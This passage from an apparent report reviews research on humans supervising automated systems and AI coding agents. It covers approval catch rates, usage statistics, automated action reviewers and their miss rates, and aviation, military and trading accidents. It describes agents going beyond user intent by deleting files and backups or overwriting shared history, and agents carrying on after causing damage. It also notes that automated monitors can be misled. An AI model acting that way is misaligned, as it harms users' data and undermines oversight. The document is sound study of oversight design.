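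Almost all of the 129 studies used simulators, and real cars can give different results. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, but those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than a typical owner would. Tests on real cars also show manufacturers don't always provide the time drivers need. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane, so the driver formally had the chance to intervene but hardly any time to do so.

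### From simulators to AI agents

The response times in these experiments don't carry over to people supervising AI agents. A driver already knows how to brake and can see the road, while an engineer may have to read logs to find out what an agent has done. The general pattern probably does carry over, because it depends on people rather than cars. People respond more slowly when they are busy with something else, some take far longer than average, and a person's first response comes well before they have real control.

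The results on deadlines apply mainly to decisions that can't wait, such as those made during an outage or a break-in. The pilots' missed conflicts are a strong reason to be wary of relying on quick human approval for these decisions.

The results on monitoring apply even when an agent has no deadline. It can still go wrong without anyone noticing, as the drones did, and its supervisor can still lose the skill to do the job by hand. Bad actions were common in these experiments. Every descent contained a conflict, and the facial recognition system was wrong in 1 of every 13 comparisons. As with the volunteers who reviewed an agent's requests, people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But a professional whose own system is at risk may try harder than a student in a simulator.

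Small samples mainly limit precision. Even if each of the 36 chances to fire on a wrong target had been independent, seven errors would fit a true error rate from about 10 to 35 per cent. Either rate is high enough to justify a safeguard, but the two would lead to very different staffing decisions. Tests with people who use coding agents avoid some of these problems, though the tests rarely involve a deadline.

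The engineer's company could get better numbers for its own case by running unannounced drills on a copy of the shop's system, including some in which the agent proposes the wrong repair. It would measure the time from the page to a correct repair. If 18 of 20 drills took less than eight minutes and two took more than fifteen, the agent's ten-minute timer would have run out in those two. The company should then choose what the agent does at ten minutes, assuming that about one time in ten nobody will have taken over.

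## Tests and usage records of people supervising AI agents

Most of the experiments with pilots and drivers put people under a deadline. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands usually has no deadline, but may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, most of them harmless. A test that Anthropic published in August 2026 put people in this position. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. In each session, the vendor made one permission request show a dangerous command, but changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

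The human supervisors refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
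| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Blocking every command that either the testers or the automated check rejected would have stopped 943, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. If supervisors review as these testers did, adding their approval to an automated check would stop very few additional commands.

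With so many testers, the true rate for people like them in this set-up is probably between 12 and 16 per cent. It is less clear how well the figure describes engineers at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a disk had been wiped. But they knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual, and every session contained a dangerous command, which an engineer might not see for months.

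The published results also leave out how many harmless requests the testers refused. Someone who refused one request in seven at random would have caught just as many dangerous commands. But ordinary users of Claude Code refuse only 3 per cent of requests, so if the testers were similar, most of their refusals were probably deliberate.

The catch rate fell from about 17 per cent to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, but differences between testers may explain part of the fall. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who click quickly were more likely to see it late, they would have lowered the late catch rate.

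The testers' low starting catch rate is more worrying than its later fall. They missed about five in six dangerous commands while still fresh, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer began each session by catching everything. On these numbers, a break could at best bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17 per cent. The test didn't vary deadlines, so it can't show how much worse the testers would have done in a hurry.

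### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used websites by themselves with people who supervised an AI agent doing similar tasks. The sites contained 16 kinds of "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Supervisors could see the agent's plan and actions side by side and could override the agent at any time. This was mostly management by exception, although the agent asked for confirmation before some steps, such as placing an order.

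People avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising, averaged over the 16 kinds. The table shows the five kinds that people working alone found hardest.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
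| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |

The researchers say supervising helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Supervisors therefore did better on ten tasks, equally well on four and worse on two. Each percentage seems to come from only about a dozen people, so the drop for forced registration could easily be due to chance.

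Supervisors improved mainly by ending tasks early. They often did this when the agent behaved unexpectedly, such as by failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they had never identified. This is reasonable for anyone who can't follow everything an agent does, but it leaves the work unfinished, and stopping an agent during an outage may keep the shop closed.

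The supervisors were also slightly less aware of the manipulation. When asked whether they had noticed any, they answered "no" 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the alternatives. Eight described switching between the plan and the live view, and often missed actions as they switched. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, so they focused on interpreting the agent rather than checking the page.

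When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, however, participants almost always examined the action first. That looks very different from the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test, but these prompts came at obviously important moments, such as a purchase, while Anthropic's dangerous command arrived among routine requests.

Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings. They wanted to make decisions with real consequences themselves, especially about money, and to choose between acceptable options. One participant asked for the top three choices instead of a finished decision, which is level 3 on the ten-level scale. These preferences match two of the criteria for asking a human, irreversible harm and choices that depend on values, though nobody had given the participants a list of criteria.

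### Checking the plan, the steps or the result

Supervisors can also choose when to check on an agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, describes four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before they delegate, draft a plan with the agent, watch it and step in while it works, and review the result.

Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves only a high-level plan can't catch an error in a single command. The engineer in the outage example might rightly approve "compress the old logs, then restart the payment server", and the agent might then compress files in the wrong folder. Approving each command would give the engineer a chance to notice the folder name, but the testers' results suggest that few people would notice it.

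*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of user checks as a scheduling problem. If the user confirms only at the end of a task, one early error can spread through later steps and force a complete restart. Confirming every step avoids this but takes a lot of time. The best interval between checks therefore depends on how long a check takes, how often the agent errs and how much work an error wastes. In a preliminary study with eight people, users repeatedly followed the same sequence of confirming, diagnosing what went wrong, correcting it and redoing the work.

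Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 2 per cent of the time. About a third of all runs will contain an error. If the user checks only at the end, an error at step 3 could mean redoing 18 steps. Checking after every five steps takes four confirmations, instead of the 20 needed to check every step, and the user never has to redo more than five steps, provided each check finds the error. That is a good compromise for editing a document, but if a step deletes data, the user has to check it before it happens.

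In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. A new interface showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The interface relied on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly counted a requirement as met, the interface showed it as met. An engineer who relies on an agent's summary of the night would have the same problem.

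*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, 2026) concludes that involving people more doesn't by itself make oversight effective. Supervisors need help recognising the moments that matter while they still have time to intervene. None of these studies is large enough to establish that plan review is generally safer than step review. It is probably sensible to use both, with people reviewing the overall plan and the agent stopping for a separate review before the few steps that nobody can undo.

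### What users approve, reject and interrupt

Experiments show what people do in a set-up that someone else designed, whereas usage records cover far more people, working on things they care about. Anthropic has published the most detailed records so far, in the article that describes its test and in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In the table, a "turn" is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user, and a "tool call" is a single action, such as running a command.

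| What Anthropic measured | Result | How it measured this |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Users' answers to prompts in Claude Code |
| Plans that users reject | 39% | Users' answers when Claude presents a plan |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Sessions of users who joined after 19 September 2025 |
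| Turns that users interrupt | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Claude Code turns, grouped by the user's experience |
| Pauses to ask for clarification | More than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest | 500,000 Claude Code sessions, grouped by the complexity of the user's goal |
| Actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, which Claude classified one at a time |

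The 97 per cent covers only requests that reached a person, and many users have arranged to see fewer. By June 2026, 62 per cent had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to let an agent run almost any command.

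Anthropic interprets the growth in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy, from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and busy pilots said they preferred the same shift. But the figures compare users at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Nobody in the sample had joined more than five months before the study came out, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who dislike supervising agents had probably left long before reaching that point.

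Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent when the user had already received enough help. The number of interruptions therefore doesn't measure how many dangers users averted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often return to find the work finished, and the records can't show what they missed.

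Agents also supervise themselves to some extent. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. This suggests that the model can recognise some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Among customers' agents, people had some part in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones.

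The share of irreversible actions is the most useful number for deciding what to leave to a person. Under strict consent, the engineer's agent might make 480 requests in a night shift. If 0.8 per cent were for irreversible actions, the engineer would have to look closely at about four, which is manageable.

Someone still has to pick out the right four. Claude classified each tool call without seeing the rest of the session, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. A call that deletes a storage volume may look recoverable on the assumption that backups exist, but at PocketOS the same call deleted the backups too. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo. Agents that make many small edits also count more heavily than agents that make a few big decisions, and some of the actions were simulations.

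Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and to label who made each one. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, or about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

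This division of labour is close to mission command. It may also explain why users give single commands so little attention, since they have mostly stopped deciding at that level. But "how" includes both which programming language to use and which files to delete, so a supervisor who delegates all of it also delegates some irreversible decisions.

### What developers say about their own habits

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review would not show, for example, that a command had deleted a file elsewhere or read a password.

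The 61 per cent figure may be less worrying than it sounds, because it includes developers who approve only one type of action without checking, even a fairly harmless one. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers. The researchers discarded 251 responses completed in under 13 minutes. This was a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it may also have removed some of the people most likely to approve a permission request without reading it.

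Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is probably because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and have more requests to get through. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant said that reading "horror stories" had made them more cautious. How closely interviewees watched an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several skipped the agent's explanations because reading them took too long.

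Most developers in the survey said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, over half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These are mostly properties of the system around an agent, so a company can work on them without waiting for a better model.

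### Damaged files and approved commands

Reports of actual damage show how human review fails outside a study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70 per cent came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused damage. The paper excludes cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

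To find the causes, the researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290 using the same definitions, and then checked its labels. Missing or poorly informed user review was a contributing cause in 105 reports, or 36 per cent. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a request that didn't show what the command would do. Six reports involved both.

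In the second kind of case, closer attention might not have helped. A request to run a setup script can look routine, and reading every word of it doesn't reveal the instructions inside the script. The researchers argue that long streams of uninformative requests lead people to allow everything. A company that responds to an accident by adding more such requests could therefore make the next accident more likely.

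Among reports that mention whether the damage was repairable, 40 per cent describe a permanent loss, 29 per cent a difficult recovery and 31 per cent an easy one. Most users noticed the harm at once, but 10 per cent found out later and 8 per cent never did. In 68 per cent of the reports that record the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

These 290 reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people rarely report a file that an agent left intact and nobody knows how many sessions produced the reports. People are also more likely to write about a total loss than a minor one, so the share of permanent losses in ordinary use is probably lower than 40 per cent. The reports do show that automatic approval and unreadable requests can both lead to damage.

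Zhong and colleagues propose moving the human decision to the end of the agent's work. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area and leaves the real files untouched. The agent can see what each command did and undo its own mistakes. The user then sees a list of the files that would change and accepts or rejects the changes, a step the agent cannot perform itself.

The system's designers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted people less. The tests were small, and the designers ran them on their own system. But by showing users effects instead of commands, the approach deals with the cause that users can do least about.

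Once an agent has read a secret, YoloFS can't undo that, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It also can't take back an email or a payment once the agent has sent it. In the full-disk example, the engineer could let the agent delete old logs, with the deletions held in the temporary area, and inspect the list in the morning, but this wouldn't free any space until someone approved the deletions.

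### When software approves first

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to inattentive human approval by having software do most of the approving. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a bounded area of the computer where it can do only limited harm. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent reviews the request.

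In an example of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, the agent carried out 9,280 within its sandbox, and the other 720 would previously have interrupted someone. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people had three questions to answer instead of 720.

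Asking users fewer questions is an improvement only if the reviewer refuses the right actions. In tests on artificial cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it refused 90.3 per cent. OpenAI cautions that the reviewer offers no guarantees, that people have misled it in tests, and that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox. When Codex operates other applications on a computer, requests for access to them still go to the user, according to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*.

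Anthropic's check is similar, but the type of action determines whether it applies. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, partly because programmers can review the edits afterwards. Commands and most other actions go through a quick filter, and anything it flags gets a slower second review. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead to a bad decision.

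The second look blocks fewer harmless actions than the quick filter but lets more dangerous ones through. In Anthropic's evaluation, the quick filter would have blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 harmless real actions by staff, and the second look cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

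In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but treated something that looked like permission as the user's consent, without verifying that it covered an action with such wide effects. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Three computer science students had trouble with a similar question in DelegationBench, so the problem may lie as much in vague instructions as in the software. Users can reduce it by naming the actions they permit.

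When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After repeated blocks, the decision goes back to the user or, if the agent has no way to ask anyone, the session ends.

This fallback protects well against an agent that keeps trying to cross a boundary. It doesn't help when the check wrongly allows a dangerous action, because nothing is blocked and so nobody is alerted. A person who sees only the refusals could think the check is stricter than it is.

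The automated check was also associated with less harm in real use, though this evidence is weaker than the controlled test. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model assessed how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

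In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps, beyond Claude Code. But its own engineers say the check could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and that it shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Under that advice, the engineer would let software approve restarts and log compression but personally review anything that touches the order database. However, telling people to review carefully doesn't ensure that they do, and Anthropic's testers were also supposed to be reviewing commands.

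### Redesigning the work of the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of the work more than the people doing it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention, judgement and subject knowledge that supervision needs. This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

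The proposed remedies change both the software and the job. An agent could prompt reviewers to record their own view before seeing its recommendation, or to state what assumption their approval depends on. It could also finish a logical unit of work before presenting the changes together. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign approval to someone who doesn't benefit from getting the action done quickly, a separation that rarely exists when a developer uses a coding agent.

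Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while a person supervising an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They accept that better tools would help, but reply that a tired reviewer still has to read and judge the explanations. The third is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, which they consider an assumption about future systems that nobody has demonstrated.

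Anthropic's usage records give the first objection some support, since experienced users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. But there is no evidence that this change helps them catch more errors. The case for the remedies is also incomplete, because it draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested the remedies together on people who supervise agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

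The two approaches overlap. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies and want to save human attention for decisions that need judgement. They would probably object less to OpenAI's reviewer removing 717 questions than to leaving the remaining three to a person who has had little practice, hasn't been following the work, and faces requests that were difficult for software to judge.

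Anthropic's test compared the check with people answering ordinary permission requests, so it doesn't settle whether better-designed human review could compete with the check. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught far more unsafe actions when the screen showed the user's restriction and linked the relevant steps. These volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers, but changing the screen still improved their results more than rest could have improved those of Anthropic's testers.

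The evidence favours letting software approve routine commands first, because people catch few problems, the requests tire them, and many users have already stopped checking. It is too early to give up on human review of the few irreversible actions, since nobody has yet measured how well people review four well-explained requests a night instead of 480 terse ones.

A company could measure this itself by planting errors, a method Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to pass them without reviewing any better. But even a few tests, used sparingly, can reveal a lot about how well someone reviews. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of bad requests would stop at least three out of five planted ones about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for someone who reviewed like Anthropic's testers.

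## Accident and incident reports

Official investigations cover cases in which a missed error killed people or cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas missing an error planted in an experiment harms no one. The best investigations reconstruct who knew what at each second. The people involved were doing their real jobs, unlike most of the volunteers in the experiments.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

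On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Vincennes shot the airliner down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing* (1988) is the US military's report on the shootdown. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the possible threat.

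Rogers had the authority to fire. After an attack on another US ship, the Stark, commanders in the Gulf had received revised rules of engagement that allowed them to fire first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent.

Most of what Rogers knew about the aircraft came from his crew. They had labelled it an F-14 fighter because their equipment picked up a signal that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner wasn't sending that signal. It may have come from a different aircraft, because the operator had aimed the equipment at the area around the airport and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

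The other evidence was ambiguous. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. It was inside a commercial air corridor but three or four miles from the centre line, and Rogers expected airliners to keep to the centre. It had also taken off 27 minutes late.

Shortly before Rogers fired, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft's flight correctly, and Fogarty could not fully explain the misreading. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

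Crowe thought neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have kept its original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would probably have acted the same way. If he is right, the original label mattered more than the mistaken one, because it meant the crew needed evidence to clear the aircraft and they had little chance of getting any in five minutes. An AI agent that treats every unlabelled file as disposable would have the same flaw. Giving its supervisor longer to respond would help only if the supervisor used the time to find out what the files were.

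The captain's approval was also a weak check on his crew's work. Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in a battle, so senior officers have to rely on their teams.

After the investigation, Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm or reject important reports, especially ones that change the assessment of the situation just before the captain might fire. He also wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that operators of the Aegis system were to take psychological tests of their readiness for combat. Nobody was disciplined, although one officer was faulted for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

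These changes would make information easier to check, but none would give the crew much more time. Aegis's long-range radar could normally give a crew more warning, but Crowe pointed out that this advantage shrank when the ship was close to an airfield. Keeping the ship further from the airfield might therefore have improved the captain's decision more than a better display would have.

### Seconds to overrule a Patriot

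Ballistic missiles leave even less time to react than an approaching aircraft does. In the 1991 and 2003 wars, US crews used the Patriot air-defence system against them in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored, an arrangement called management by exception. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco write in *The Human Side of Automation* (US Army Research Laboratory, 2005) that this mode worked against the missiles. But Patriot also attacked friendly aircraft an "unacceptable number" of times, particularly in 2003, because it misclassified what its radar was tracking.

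On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews had authority to overrule the software but only seconds to do so, and their information about each target came largely from the system they were supposed to check.

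A crew can hold fire on a suspected aircraft while it looks for more evidence, but a ballistic missile may land in the meantime. Requiring human consent to fire on aircraft but not on missiles therefore seems sensible, provided the software that fires doesn't also classify the target. If it does, mistaking an aircraft for a missile also removes the human review. An AI agent could cause the same problem if it may skip approval in emergencies and decides for itself what counts as an emergency.

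Hawley and colleagues consider a return to manual operation impossible against modern threats. Like Bainbridge, they warn that supervising an automatic system erodes situation awareness and skill. They also say the designers of air-defence systems don't understand the supervisor's job well. They want system design, job aids, and the selection and training of operators to reflect how supervising a system differs from operating it.

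The Defense Science Board, which also studied Patriot's performance in 2003, called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. More control would not have helped the Tornado's crew much unless the operators also had a better way to tell an aircraft from a missile.

The crew of the Vincennes identified the target and their captain decided to fire, whereas Patriot's software identified its targets and people could overrule it. Both the ship and the Patriot system attacked the wrong aircraft. Neither human approval nor a human veto is enough if the person cannot independently check what the target is.

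### Opposite instructions over Lake Constance

In the next case, a machine gave the correct instruction in time, but a crew followed a person instead. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

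BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller instructed the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
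| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot and began to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reported their descent to the controller |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

One member of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had received the controller's instruction first and had already begun to descend. They had 36 seconds to work out which instruction had priority while also looking for the other aircraft in the dark.

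The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued instructions, and he had noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart. He was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, an arrangement that BFU found the company's management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilots' website Code7700, adds that telephones and warning systems were out of service without his knowledge. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, and in that time he would have had to hear the report, understand it and turn the Tupolev around.

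The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. It wasn't clear enough to everyone whether TCAS or the controller had the final authority. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's view that the design of TCAS leaves crews no option but to follow its instructions. But BFU also found that the rules of international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory.

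Either instruction could have worked if both crews had followed the same source. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended, the planes might well have missed each other. The case for giving TCAS priority is that it reacts faster than a controller and coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas a controller may be busy or working from old information. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, later made TCAS's priority explicit. Controllers also stop directing an aircraft once its crew report following TCAS.

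A company with several automated safeguards needs a similar rule. Suppose one program moves the shop to its backup because the main database looks damaged, and the engineer, who can't see why, orders an agent to move it back. If neither command has priority, the agent may carry out both in turn and make the damage worse. The engineer could decide beforehand that the safeguard takes priority for the first ten minutes and must display the reason for the switch.

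In 2004 a man whose family had died in the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision killed the air traffic controller, although Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) traced the collision partly to staffing practices at the controller's employer.

### Giving the machine the last seconds

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

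The US Air Force began fitting the system in 2014, and it has since saved at least ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but he was unconscious and could neither consent to an automatic recovery nor veto one. The system pulled the jet out of its dive.

The machine's authority is easy to justify here. A pilot hardly ever wants to fly into the ground, so the system doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. Terrain also doesn't move, unlike ships and airliners. A needless pull-up would usually do little harm beyond spoiling a manoeuvre, and the designers made the system wait until the last moment to avoid that. If it activated much earlier, it would interrupt pilots flying low on purpose, and they might switch it off.

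The equivalent for agents would be a program that blocks writes to a database when it detects that someone is erasing large parts of it. The block would be narrow and easy to lift, and it could take effect within the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion lasted. The program would need to be separate from the agent, which might otherwise treat the block as an obstacle to its task.

The count of pilots saved is unusual evidence because it records successes. But someone has to judge from flight data that each pilot would have crashed without the system, and the count leaves out accidents the system failed to prevent.

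### Ninety-seven emails

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had time to prevent its accident, but nobody noticed the warnings. When the firm installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, a technician missed one. On the morning of 1 August 2012, that server began running an old, disused function that kept sending orders even after they had been filled.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the timeline in a 2013 order against Knight. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the order software. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

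The software was meant to fill 212 small customer orders. Over about 45 minutes, it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The software needed no approval for individual orders. Knight's staff had the authority to shut it down, but they had no written procedures for this kind of emergency and didn't know what was causing the trades. They made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

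Knight had 89 minutes to act on the emails, far longer than the crew of the Vincennes had, but nobody noticed the problem. More emails would probably not have helped. A message that staff need to act on has to reach a particular person, explain what could happen and stand out from routine messages. For a fault this expensive, it may be safer for the warning to stop the software until someone responds.

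The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Investors had already rescued the firm within days of the accident, and it merged with another trading company in 2013. The SEC also criticised Knight for not linking the trades building up in its internal account to a firm-wide risk limit. Such a limit could have stopped the orders even if nobody knew which server was faulty.

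Stock exchanges use a similar idea for the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. Separate rules pause trading in individual stocks. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days.

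The exchange's software pauses trading automatically, and people then decide what to do next. This works fairly well because a price fall is easy to measure, a 15-minute pause is easy to end, and traders can use the time to find out whether the fall reflects real news. An agent could likewise stop after deleting a set number of files in an hour, even if each deletion was allowed.

Pauses can also do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. Regulators then suspended it and said it had done more harm than good, since investors may hurry to sell if they expect a halt to stop them from selling later. Trading halts also respond to prices, so they don't reliably catch a single firm that is losing money fast, and Knight's own limit would have protected it better than the market's.

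### Agents that kept going

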